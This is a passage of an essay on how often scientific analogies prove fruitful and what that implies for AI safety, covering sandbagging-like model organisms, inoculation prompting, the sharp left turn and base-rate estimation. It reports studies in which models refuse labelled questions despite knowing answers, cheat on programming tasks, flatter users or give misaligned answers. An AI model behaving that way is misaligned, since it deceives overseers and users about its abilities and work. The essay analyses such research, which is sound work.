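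Training then rewarded correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. The model soon responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on the A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Accuracy on the B questions fell because training had selected the behaviour of refusing to answer them, not because the model had forgotten the answers.

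The mathematics behind the design is short. If the model behaves as Alice with probability *w*₁ and as Bob with probability *w*₂, and the two earn average rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, its expected reward is

*J* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂

On questions labelled A, Bob always refuses, so *r*₂ is zero, and the model can raise *J* only by increasing *w*₁. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version with any number of fixed behaviours, training pushes towards zero the probability of every behaviour that earns less than the best one. The calculation does not rule out that the behaviour that earns the most is bad on questions outside the training set.

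In a further experiment, they labelled tasks with years. After training on the 2025 tasks, the model did better on those but still did poorly on the ones labelled 2026 and 2027. Developers who keep retraining a model on current tasks could therefore still find that it does poorly on the next year's.

Biology contributed little to this design, which came from the idea of a mixture of behaviours. The comparison is also weakest on shared ancestry, the part biologists depend on most. Biologists can learn about human disease from mice because mice and humans inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. Barzdukas and colleagues built the flaw into their model, and they acknowledge that it may not closely resemble failures that arise naturally. They present the model as proof that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere, and as a test case for detection methods.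 A closer biological equivalent would be a mouse engineered to have a disease. The name may still have helped by making it seem respectable to build a faulty model on purpose.

### Inoculation prompting

A model sometimes learns both something useful and something unwanted from the available training data. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers add to the training data an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

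In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters. Without an added instruction, it learned both habits. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. On three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced its misaligned answers afterwards, but it still learned narrow skills such as writing insecure code.

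*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method against cheating on programming tasks, excessive agreement with users, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and toxic language. In all four settings it reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of ability. But small changes in wording could matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

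The comparison with vaccination is false in an important respect. A vaccine works by changing the immune system so that it reacts faster to the real germ, whereas Tan and colleagues think an inoculation prompt works by reducing how much training changes the model. The instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to answer in Spanish as a general habit.

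They tested this explanation by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" also worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who used capitals.

Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best drew out the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave the best protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. The rule failed in a fifth case, where none of the instructions drew out any cheating before training but they still reduced it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to draw out harmful behaviour, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests.

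Anyone who took the vaccine analogy literally might also expect too much protection. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

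The method looks fruitful so far. Dubiński and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic has already used it in training its own models. But the vaccine analogy probably gave the method its name and had little to do with its discovery. Betley and colleagues had already found that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the code was described in the training data as being for teaching purposes, which is much the same method. Wichers and two colleagues from the same study also co-wrote a paper on a similar method called "recontextualisation", a name that doesn't come from medicine. The published papers don't show how the idea first occurred to anyone, though, and the case of Dunbar's biologist shows how easily a researcher can forget where an idea came from.

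### The sharp left turn

Evolution, model organisms and inoculation prompting are easy to find because people have published experiments about them. Analogies that never led to an experiment are harder to find, and picking one because it failed would bias the sample in the other direction. A 2023 essay contest offers a way to choose without looking at the outcome. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, invited essays that might change its views on AI risk and received 135. It gave two first prizes of $50,000, one for an essay about financial markets and the other for Pope's essay about the sharp left turn. The analogy Pope attacked is therefore the only one at the centre of a first-prize essay. This method still favours analogies that were already well known.

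The *sharp left turn* is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters of this prediction point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. They expect something inside an AI system to outpace its training in the same way.

Pope explains the human case by culture. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Before culture, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the animal died. He calculates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers do not throw away learning on that scale, so he sees no similar gain available to an AI system. His account of animals is too simple,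 since songbirds and chimpanzees also learn from their elders, but human culture clearly accumulates far more.

Pope's critic replies that AI systems doing AI research would resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, and could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Pope accepts that AI research by AI systems could cause very rapid progress, but he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one, and he denies that evolution is a reason to expect it.

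Neither Pope nor his critic turned the analogy into an experiment whose result both would accept. Pope wanted to study the risks in current systems, but his critic answered that this assumes current systems can show what far more capable ones will do. Pope cited experiments on two-level training, in which one learning process shapes another, but these came from ordinary machine learning research. The analogy behind the sharp left turn is so far sterile by the definition used for the ether and the atom. A sudden jump in AI abilities would make the prediction look better, but if the jump came from AI systems doing AI research, it would not show that evolution had been a good reason to expect it.

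## How the share of fruitful analogies could be estimated

The essay contest offered a way to pick an AI safety analogy without regard to how it had turned out. The American psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a similar approach in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992). He wanted philosophers of science to supplement their usual case studies with statistical analysis of episodes drawn at random from the history of science. Nobody seems to have done this for analogies.

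### Sampling episodes at random

Meehl pointed out that most advice on doing science consists of rules of thumb. Preferring simple theories, for example, sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Anyone who recommends it is claiming that it works more often than not, which is a claim about frequency. A case study can suggest such a claim but can't show how often the rule works.

Meehl had learned to distrust expert impressions in his own field. About 175 studies had compared experienced clinicians' judgments with simple formulas, and the clinicians were almost never more accurate. He expected philosophers to have the same trouble when they weigh dozens of case studies in their heads.

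Meehl developed the proposal with David Faust, another clinical psychologist. Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions*, note that the history of science is so large that it contains support for almost any view. Among tens of thousands of episodes, an approach that works 1 per cent of the time still has hundreds of successes. A poor method can even produce more successes than a good one if scientists try it more often. A method that works 1 per cent of the time produces 100 successes in 10,000 tries, while one that works 10 per cent of the time produces only 50 in 500 tries.

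Meehl advised starting with modest theories, such as how chlorophyll works or how tuberculosis spreads, rather than with those of Newton or Darwin. There are many to choose from, since Faust and Meehl think there may be hundreds about digestion alone. They would use old cases, whose outcomes are already known, and have several judges rate each one.

When Faust, as a graduate student, described an early version of the idea to the head of a philosophy department, the philosopher replied that if Faust was right, "my life work has been a waste". Faust later lectured on it about a dozen times, and the philosophers, historians and sociologists who heard him mostly misunderstood it or were hostile. Experienced chief executives liked it, because they had lost money by trusting their own judgment over the figures.

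Meehl's method of selecting theories would not work for analogies. He suggested drawing theories from standard textbooks and treatises and dropping any that had not lasted long enough to attract many experiments. This suited his purpose of finding out whether a theory's early performance predicts its long-term fate, but it would exclude most of the failures from a study of success rates. Faust and Meehl also suggest avoiding cases with ambiguous outcomes at first, which would exclude Nicholson's atom and much of the *Philosophical Transactions*.

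### Forty entries from the reference books

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has used random sampling to test a claim about past theories. Many theories that once worked well turned out to be false, such as the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Some philosophers infer that today's theories will probably turn out to be false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction. The usual evidence for it is a list of twelve abandoned theories and entities that Larry Laudan published in 1981. Laudan was looking for failures, so his list has the opposite bias from a list of fruitful analogies.

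In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched Oxford dictionaries of physics and chemistry and an Oxford companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and picked 40 at random. He judged that scientists still accept 32 of them (80 per cent), are still debating 5 and have abandoned 3: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis.

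He also searched Springer journals for "posit" and related words. Fifty random results from the life sciences yielded 32 things whose existence scientists currently accept, and fifty from physics yielded 42. Finally, he compared how often words appear in the JSTOR archive. "Oxygen" long ago became more common than "phlogiston", and since 1995 more than half of the physics papers each year have contained the word "field".

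The philosopher K. Brad Wray called an earlier study of this kind by Mizrahi preliminary, and thought it premature to settle the matter with samples of 40 theories and 40 laws. A sample of 40 is small enough that chance alone leaves a range of about 65 to 90 per cent around Mizrahi's figure of 80 per cent.

A larger sample from the same books would not fix the main problem, because a dictionary of chemistry explains the terms that chemists need now. Mizrahi replies, correctly, that these books include discarded theories, but a discarded theory may still be much less likely to get an entry. If editors are ten times as likely to include an accepted idea as an abandoned one, the selection formula turns his ratio of 32 to 3 into roughly even odds.

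The sample also includes "oxidation", "cell" and "energy transfer", which are hardly theories that chemists or biologists might have given up. Mizrahi classes "jumping genes" as debated, although biologists have accepted for decades that some stretches of DNA move around the genome.

The other searches are weaker evidence. Scientists writing since the 1980s naturally mention things they believe in. Comparing the 32 and 42 with Laudan's 12 shows little, because Laudan could have added more to his list. The JSTOR figures show that a few ideas have lasted for centuries. Mizrahi argues that this would not happen if the history of science were a graveyard of theories, but most theories could be abandoned even if a few survive.

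Mizrahi's method is still better than choosing cases by hand. He stated his search terms, drew the sample at random and published the list, so anyone can check his verdicts.

### A study of analogies

A study of analogies should begin with a *sampling frame*, the list from which the researchers draw their cases. They need to fix this list before they know which analogies proved fruitful, and the people who compiled the original records should not have known either. All the research articles published in several journals over a stated period would work, provided that some of the journals are obscure. The researchers would draw articles at random and read them in full, since a word search misses some comparisons.

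Grant applications might be an even better sampling frame for recent decades. Applicants must explain why they expect an idea to work before they know whether it will, and an archive that keeps rejected applications also preserves ideas that never reached a journal. Faust and Meehl proposed studying grants for a different reason, to find out what predicts a project's success. They pointed out that one agency often funds an application that another has rejected, so researchers can follow some of the rejected ideas.

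The next step is to decide what counts as one analogy. A workable rule is to count once each combination of source, target and main feature carried over, however many papers repeat it. Algorithms based on gravity and on electric charge would then count as two analogies, even though both use an inverse-square law. A stricter rule could merge them. Either rule is defensible if the researchers choose it in advance and apply it to successes and failures alike.

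Researchers would also need to test whether the author pursued the analogy, for example by using it to derive a consequence, plan an experiment or build a model. This would exclude comparisons that only illustrate a point. While reading, they would record how distant the source was and whether the idea looked speculative at the time, because both are hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known.

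Scoring is harder to do blind, because anyone who reads about spinning cells and idle wheels in the ether will recognise Maxwell. One solution is for one team to extract the analogies and write a neutral description of each idea, leaving out the author's name and the comparison. A second team then traces what happened to the idea without knowing whether it came from an analogy. This won't hide the most famous cases, but a random sample should contain few of them.

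The judges should answer specific questions as well as give an overall verdict. Faust and Meehl describe a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors rated biopsy slides from terminally ill patients, first on several features and then on the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of some of the feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. For analogies, the questions could include whether anyone tested the idea, whether later researchers built on the result, and whether a textbook still contains it.

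Having several judges makes the scores more reliable. If the scores of any two judges correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, averaging the ratings of three judges gives a reliability of 0.75, and averaging those of five gives 0.83. But averaging does not correct a mistake that all the judges share, and even a small tendency to be generous matters when successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 analogies are fruitful, and the judges recognise all 20 but also credit 5 per cent of the other 980. They will report 69 successes, or 6.9 per cent, and 49 of those will be mistakes. It would therefore be sensible to check every apparent success again.

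The follow-up period has to be the same for every analogy. Scoring each one at 10, 25 and 50 years would show how long analogies take to become fruitful. MacCullagh's ether would count as fruitful at 50 years but not at 25. A 50-year follow-up done in 2026 could include only analogies from 1976 or earlier, which would exclude nearly all of those in AI safety.

Finally, the study needs a comparison group of ideas that came from something other than an analogy, such as a surprising result, a calculation or a routine change to an earlier experiment. These ideas should come from the same journals and years and be scored the same way. Authors do not always report where an idea came from, as Dunbar's hamster researcher showed, so some ideas that began as analogies would end up in the comparison group. If these errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

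Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that the analogies caused the successes. Better scientists might use more analogies, so a historian would still have to examine each fruitful case.

### How many cases

The margin of error for a measured rate *p* in a random sample of *n* cases, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Measuring a rate of 2 per cent to within one percentage point, at 95 per cent confidence, requires 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01², or about 750 cases. Only about 15 of those would be successes. Narrowing the margin to half a point requires four times as many cases, about 3,000.

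A study may also find no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if there are no successes in 300 cases, the rate is probably below 1 per cent. The 3/*n* approximation is inaccurate for very small samples. If all four of Dunbar's distant analogies had been failed attempts at a discovery, the exact calculation would still allow a rate as high as 53 per cent.

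These figures assume that the cases are independent, but analogies from the same author or laboratory are not. If each author contributes five analogies and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the required number of analogies rises by 40 per cent, from about 750 to about 1,050.

Comparing two sources of ideas takes even more work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between shares of 2 and 5 per cent, a study needs nearly 600 cases from each source. For shares of 2 and 3 per cent, it needs about 3,800 from each.

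Few existing collections are large enough. The search of the *Philosophical Transactions* found 335 usable documents from more than a century, and only 97 of them used an analogy to make a prediction. The study would also take a lot of work. If a judge needs a day to trace one case, three judges each scoring 750 cases would need about ten years of working time in total, which is more reasonable for a research programme than for one historian. A rough answer would take much less work, since about 150 cases with no successes would be enough to show that the rate is probably below 2 per cent.

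### Why the earlier rates cannot be averaged

None of the bodies of analogies examined so far meets these conditions. The table shows how each of them falls short.

| Body of analogies | What was counted | Share counted as successful | What was missed | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether models | 9 named models | 22% in their own field, 56% in any field | Models by obscure authors, variants grouped together | Too high |
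| Atomic models, 1903–13 | 8 published models | 38% strict, 63% generous | Models that left little trace | Too high |
| *Philosophical Transactions* | 12 quoted analogies | 25% right, 67% at least partly right | Unprinted analogies, those without the word "analogy" | Too high, since a right conclusion need not be fruitful |
| Molecular biology laboratories | 99 analogies at 16 meetings | None measured | What became of each analogy | Any rate would be too high, because the laboratories were chosen for past success |
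| Design website | 707 concepts that cited a source | 16% shortlisted | Whether anyone built the ideas | Too high, since a shortlist is an easier test |
| Nature-inspired algorithms | About 500 algorithms | 0.6% to 1.2% | Forgotten early failures, good methods nobody tested properly | Too low for serious attempts |
| AI safety | 4 analogies followed individually | None measured | Analogies that led to no experiment, late successes | Unclear |

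Averaging these figures would be meaningless. The mean of the lower figures from the five rows that have one is about 20 per cent, but pooling the cases gives about 124 successes in 1,236 attempts, or 10 per cent. The pooled figure depends on which collection is largest. Most of the successes come from the design website, and without it the figure falls to 2 per cent, because nearly all the remaining cases are algorithms.

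More cases of the same kind would not improve the estimate, because the success rates measure different things, such as whether a panel likes a design concept or whether physicists still use something from an ether model long afterwards. Most of the biases push the rate up by an unknown amount, so they don't cancel out.

Comparisons within one collection are safer. On the design website, the same panel judged both kinds of concept, and those with distant sources did worse than those with near ones. Most of the classical algorithms came from the early years, and this remained true even with a generous allowance for forgotten failures.

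Applying a rate to a new analogy is also difficult because the analogy belongs to several groups, each of which might have a different rate. The comparison between evolution and the training of neural networks, for example, is a distant analogy, an analogy in computer science and an analogy in a young field. No rule determines which group to use, a difficulty known as the *reference-class problem*. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases. If researchers divided 750 analogies into ten equal groups, a group with no successes could still have a true rate of 4 per cent. They should also choose the groups before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that suits their argument.

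*Thinking through Historical Cases*, a blog post on the use of history in philosophy, raises a similar worry that lessons from one period may not apply to another because the methods and standards of science change so much. A rate from the eighteenth century may therefore be a poor guide to the twenty-first, which is a reason to sample several periods and see whether the rate changes.

### Can anyone know such a base rate?

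Philosophers have argued about a similar question for more than twenty years. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle. In 2000 Colin Howson objected that this "no-miracles argument" leaves out the base rate of true theories, and in 2001 Peter Lewis made the same objection to the pessimistic induction. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) applied the objection to both arguments and used it to explain why the dispute seems impossible to settle.

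Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, and only one of them is ill. Similarly, if true theories are rare enough, most successful theories could be false even if success is a good sign of truth.

Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can find the base rate of true theories. If realists had an independent way to tell which theories are true, they would not need the no-miracles argument. Without one, assuming that many theories are true begs the question against their opponents. They also see no neutral way to count theories, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Even a random sample of past theories would not establish the base rate. It would be like moving half the balls from one urn to another and drawing only from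 the second, which describes the first urn only if both contain the same mixture.

The charge of begging the question is much weaker against a study of analogies. People who have a disease eventually show symptoms, but as Magnus and Callender point out, a true theory shows no further sign of being true. A fruitful analogy does show signs, such as physicists' continued use of Maxwell's extra term, which anyone can check without deciding whether electromagnetic theory is true. Judges may disagree about borderline cases, but they can begin without assuming the answer.

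The other two problems remain. A measured rate always depends on a rule for counting analogies, and no such rule is neutral, as Cauchy's several elastic solids showed. A sample of past analogies also doesn't show how future ones will turn out. But Magnus and Callender accept base rates in what they call "retail" arguments, which concern one kind of thing rather than science as a whole. For example, physicists looking for the W particle needed to know how often ordinary collisions would imitate its traces, and they could work this out from independently tested theories. Asking what share of analogies in certain journals led to a lasting result within 50 years is closer to that kind of question than to asking what share of all theories are true.

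Several philosophers deny that realists commit the base rate fallacy when they make the no-miracles argument. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge treats a theory as if it were drawn at random from a population, which is not how scientists come to accept one. Devitt (2019), in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, argues that realists defend only a restricted group of current theories. A conference abstract, *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), holds that people commit the fallacy only if they have access to the base rate, which in this case they don't. By that standard, someone who defends analogies by listing famous successes doesn't commit the fallacy either, but the list still gives no reason to think that the share of fruitful analogies is high.

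Henderson's point about random sampling matters for analogies too, because scientists pursue only the comparisons that seem promising to them. A study can still sample at random from the analogies they pursued. Anyone who thinks a particular scientist chooses better than most would need evidence, such as the scientist's earlier record.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann tried in 2018 to rescue the no-miracles argument with a frequency. Suppose that a false theory has at most a probability *k* of succeeding anyway. The overall probability of success can't then exceed the probability that a theory is true plus *k*, which gives

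P(true) ≥ P(success) − *k*

If 30 per cent of the theories in a field succeed and *k* is 5 per cent, at least 25 per cent of all the field's theories are true. Dawid and Hartmann estimate the probability of success from the field's record.

Florian Boge objected that other theories' successes may provide little evidence about a new one. He imagined a group of fairly successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece and asked why we should expect a new forecaster to do as well if we know nothing about her methods.

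*How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström, 2025) defends using the record. If we know only which field a theory belongs to, we should treat the theory as a random pick from that field, so its chance of success equals our best estimate of the field's success rate. Each new success or failure changes that estimate. Anyone who thinks a particular theory is different has to say how it differs and why that matters.

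The same reasoning works for analogies. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that 1 per cent or 20 per cent of the analogies in a field are fruitful. The researcher should give a new analogy a 10.5 per cent chance of being fruitful. If ten randomly chosen analogies from the field are then sterile, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. If instead the first one chosen is fruitful, the chance rises to about 19 per cent.

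Nyström admits that a small record leaves a lot to personal opinion, and that it is hard to say what counts as a theory, a success or a field. The dispute continues, and Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, considers the prospects for a purely probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument "dim". But the part of Nyström's defence that matters for analogies requires only a record of successes and failures not selected by outcome, whether or not realism is true.

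### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science, would doubt that a general rate is worth having. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad ones. Philosophers have proposed increasingly elaborate rules, but each leaves something to intuition. In his view, a particular fact about the two systems justifies each sound inference from one to the other, and the way to assess the inference is to investigate that fact.

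When Galileo looked at the Moon through a telescope, he saw bright points in the dark part, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit area, as mountain peaks on Earth do at sunrise. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains and calculated that the highest rise about four miles. Norton argues that the inference depended mainly on the dark patches being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, and little on the resemblance to the Earth. Any uneven body lit from one side would have served as well for comparison.

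Engineers treat analogies as factual matters too. The Reynolds analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds, compares the way a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls with the way it loses heat. In its modern form it is an equation,

*f*/8 = St

where *f* measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so the equation would save engineers a lot of trouble. They tested it and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

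A single analogy can also succeed on one question and fail on another. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid, held together by surface tension while the electric repulsion between protons pushes it apart. In this model, a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. The figure for the common form of uranium is about 36, close enough to the limit to help explain why uranium nuclei can split. But the model predicted the energy levels of nuclei badly. Someone who scored the analogy simply as fruitful would not record where it works and where it fails, which is what a nuclear physicist most needs to know.

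Norton is right that facts of this kind are better than a general rate when they are available. But scientists often have to decide whether to pursue an analogy before anyone has found the relevant fact. Norton says that the analogies between heat and a fluid, and between light and other waves, seemed quite strong until new discoveries undermined them. Someone judging only from what physicists knew at the time would have been too confident in both. A record of how often equally convincing analogies had failed would have been a reason for caution.

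An estimate can also combine a starting rate with evidence about a particular case by expressing the rate as odds and multiplying the odds by the strength of that evidence. The table shows the resulting chance that an analogy is fruitful for two starting rates.

| Evidence about the particular analogy | Starting rate 2% | Starting rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| 10 times likelier if the analogy is fruitful | 17% | 71% |
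| 1,000 times likelier if the analogy is fruitful | 95% | 99.6% |

The starting rate hardly matters when the evidence is decisive, as Norton would expect, but when the evidence is moderate, it can determine whether an analogy is likely to be fruitful. A rate is therefore most useful early in a field's development, when researchers have an attractive comparison and little else. Once they can test the comparison directly, as the engineers did with pipes, they will usually learn more from the test than from 750 case histories.

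## What a low success rate implies for speculative analogies in AI safety

A low success rate is not necessarily a reason to stop using speculative analogies in AI safety. Nobody knows the true rate, but even if only one analogy in a hundred is fruitful, it can be worth running an experiment that an analogy suggests. However, a researcher who offers an analogy as evidence of danger needs to know how often analogies of that kind lead to true conclusions.

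### When a long shot is worth taking

Let *p* be the chance that an analogy proves fruitful, *V* the value of a success, *c* the cost of testing the analogy, and *h* the harm that a sterile one does, for example by leading other researchers into the same dead end. The analogy is worth pursuing if

*pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*h* > 0

In an invented example measured in weeks of a researcher's work, a success is worth 1,000 weeks (*V*), the test takes 2 weeks (*c*), and the success rate *p* is 0.01. If a sterile analogy wastes 3 weeks of other people's time (*h*), the expected gain is 10 − 2 − 2.97, or about +5 weeks. If it wastes 10 weeks, the expected gain is 10 − 2 − 9.9, or about −2 weeks. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a low rate alone doesn't show whether the bet is worth taking. The bet breaks even when *p* equals (*c* + *h*)/(*V* + *h*), which is 0.5 per cent in the first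 case and 1.2 per cent in the second.

It is easy to exaggerate *V*, which should include only what the analogy adds. Other physicists were close to connecting light with electromagnetism when Maxwell did it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else would soon have reached the same result, a success worth 1,000 weeks is worth only 400, and the gain of 5 weeks becomes a loss of about 1. Even a positive figure doesn't justify pursuing the analogy if an ordinary experiment would make better use of the same two weeks.

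A cheap preliminary test can improve the odds a great deal. Suppose that a test passes 80 per cent of fruitful analogies and 10 per cent of sterile ones. Out of 1,000 analogies, 10 are fruitful and 8 of them pass, along with 99 of the 990 sterile ones. The fruitful share of those that pass is 8 in 107, or about 7.5 per cent. Further tests of the same quality raise it quickly:

| Tests passed | Fruitful share of the remaining analogies | Share of fruitful analogies not yet rejected |
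|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 39% | 64% |
| 3 | 84% | 51% |

The table assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. Two experiments on the same simple video game would probably share some flaws, so the second would add less evidence. By the third test, the researchers have also rejected about half of the fruitful analogies, which in 1870 would have included MacCullagh's ether.

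Screening can turn the loss in the first example into a gain. Suppose the preliminary test takes one working day, or 0.2 weeks, and only the analogies that pass go on to the full two-week test. With *h* at 10 weeks, 1,000 analogies require 200 weeks of screening and 214 weeks of full tests, and the sterile ones that pass the screening lead to 990 weeks of harm. The eight successes are worth 8,000 weeks. The average gain is about 6.6 weeks per analogy, compared with a loss of about 2 without screening. This works only if a sterile analogy does little harm before the screening, so it helps to test an idea before promoting it.

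### The case for tolerance

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument for accepting a high failure rate in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that later ran the AI essay contest. He was willing to fund projects that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail if their expected value was high enough. On this view, a grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

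Karnofsky argued that anyone who insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. This applies well to a young field, because a researcher who waits for good evidence before pursuing a speculative analogy leaves the discovery to someone else.

Karnofsky's historical examples are weaker support for his argument. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's early work on crop yields, which helped to start the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He suggested that one such success could make up for many similar projects that failed. It could, but the argument depends on how many failed, and famous successes don't show that. He acknowledged that hits are rare and probably hard to predict.

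Karnofsky also compared philanthropy with venture capital, where a few investments pay for the rest. An investor can't lose more than the stake, so *h* is small. A funder who spreads money over a hundred analogies is in a similar position if a failed project costs only its grant. A government that bases a law on one comparison is making a single bet, and may do harm well beyond its budget. Karnofsky allowed for this by advising funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do as well as how much good a successful one might do.

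His argument covers only heuristic use. He distinguished a willingness to back unproven ideas from arrogance, partly in that people who back such ideas should say openly how uncertain they are. A funder can, without contradiction, pay for work on an analogy they think is probably wrong.

### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, is much less patient with analogies. In *Failure by Analogy* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he suggests asking how shocked one could justifiably be if a prediction failed. Astronomers who had calculated Mercury's position from a thoroughly tested theory could justifiably be shocked if the planet turned up in the orbit of Mars, but someone who expected house prices to rise next year because they had risen for twenty years could not justifiably be shocked if they didn't.

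He gives the example of inventors who built flying machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs. The Wright brothers looked at birds too, but they could explain their aeroplane without mentioning them, since its wings push air downwards and this holds the machine up. Explaining the aeroplane without birds is much the same test as removing the wolves from the grey wolf optimiser.

Yudkowsky concedes that analogies often work well in mathematics, where a mathematician can prove whatever the analogy suggested and quickly learns which analogies are reliable. Some of his readers replied that scientists can do the same by treating analogies as guesses and testing them. He partly agrees. In *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), he grants that flapping wings were "worth trying once", as long as people notice when the idea keeps failing. He mainly objects to using analogies as evidence,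 so he and Karnofsky differ more in tone than in substance.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples has turned out badly for him. In a companion post, he mocked the hope that a computer program would become intelligent because its "neurons" made it resemble a brain, comparing this to building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance was poor evidence, since an earthworm has neurons too, and the likeness to a brain doesn't explain why modern networks work. He also said he respected researchers who understood what their networks could and could not do. But anyone who dismissed neural networks as unproductive in 2008 would have missed an extremely valuable line of research.

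Another reader objected that a few failed analogies are not much reason to distrust analogies in general. The objection is sound, since Yudkowsky picked these examples to make a point.

### How AI safety differs from physics

Physicists had time to test Maxwell's theory. He proposed electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz first produced them in a laboratory in the late 1880s. AI safety researchers may have less time to test their analogies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An analogy with today's systems may therefore be out of date before anyone has finished testing it.

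The relevant *p* is therefore the chance that an analogy is fruitful in time. Suppose that one analogy in a hundred is eventually fruitful, but only a quarter of those are fruitful within the decade when the results would matter. Then *p* falls to 0.0025, and the original gain of 5 weeks becomes a loss of about 2.5 weeks. A short deadline is a reason to prefer analogies that suggest an experiment for next month over those that might one day inspire a theory.

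Speculative analogies in AI safety are also harder to test than Bohr's was. His critics could compare his calculated ratio of 4.00162 with a measured 4.0016. AI safety researchers can run experiments faster than most physicists could, but usually on systems much weaker than the ones that worry them. A negative result on a small model may mean that the analogy is wrong, or only that the model is too small to show the effect. If supporters can always choose the second explanation, the experiment can't refute the analogy.

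The largest difference is that governments may act on an analogy before anyone has tested it. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Officials thought Milford Haven was the most similar port and considered no others. Critics pointed out that the port had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

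A researcher can drop a failed analogy the next day, but a law based on it may last for years, and companies and regulators will have arranged their work around it. In the formula, moving an idea from the laboratory into policy raises *h* steeply but leaves *p* unchanged.

Because waiting can also be harmful, a precaution may be worth taking against a danger that will probably never arise, just as a research idea may be worth trying when it will probably fail. But to justify the precaution, a government needs an estimate of how likely the danger is, which the share of analogies that prove fruitful doesn't provide.

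### Fruitful analogies are not evidence

Two of the nine ether models produced lasting results about light or electricity, although none described a real mechanism. If a physicist in 1890 had argued that space was probably full of vortices because ether models had a good record, the conclusion would have been wrong no matter how good the record was.

If analogies with biology often led to good experiments, that would be a reason to try another one, but it would not be evidence that an AI system will turn on its makers. The experiments themselves can be evidence. We can learn something about trained agents from the ones that ran past the coin in CoinRun, whatever first gave researchers the idea of moving it. But the experiment and the comparison with evolution behind it are not two independent reasons for concern.

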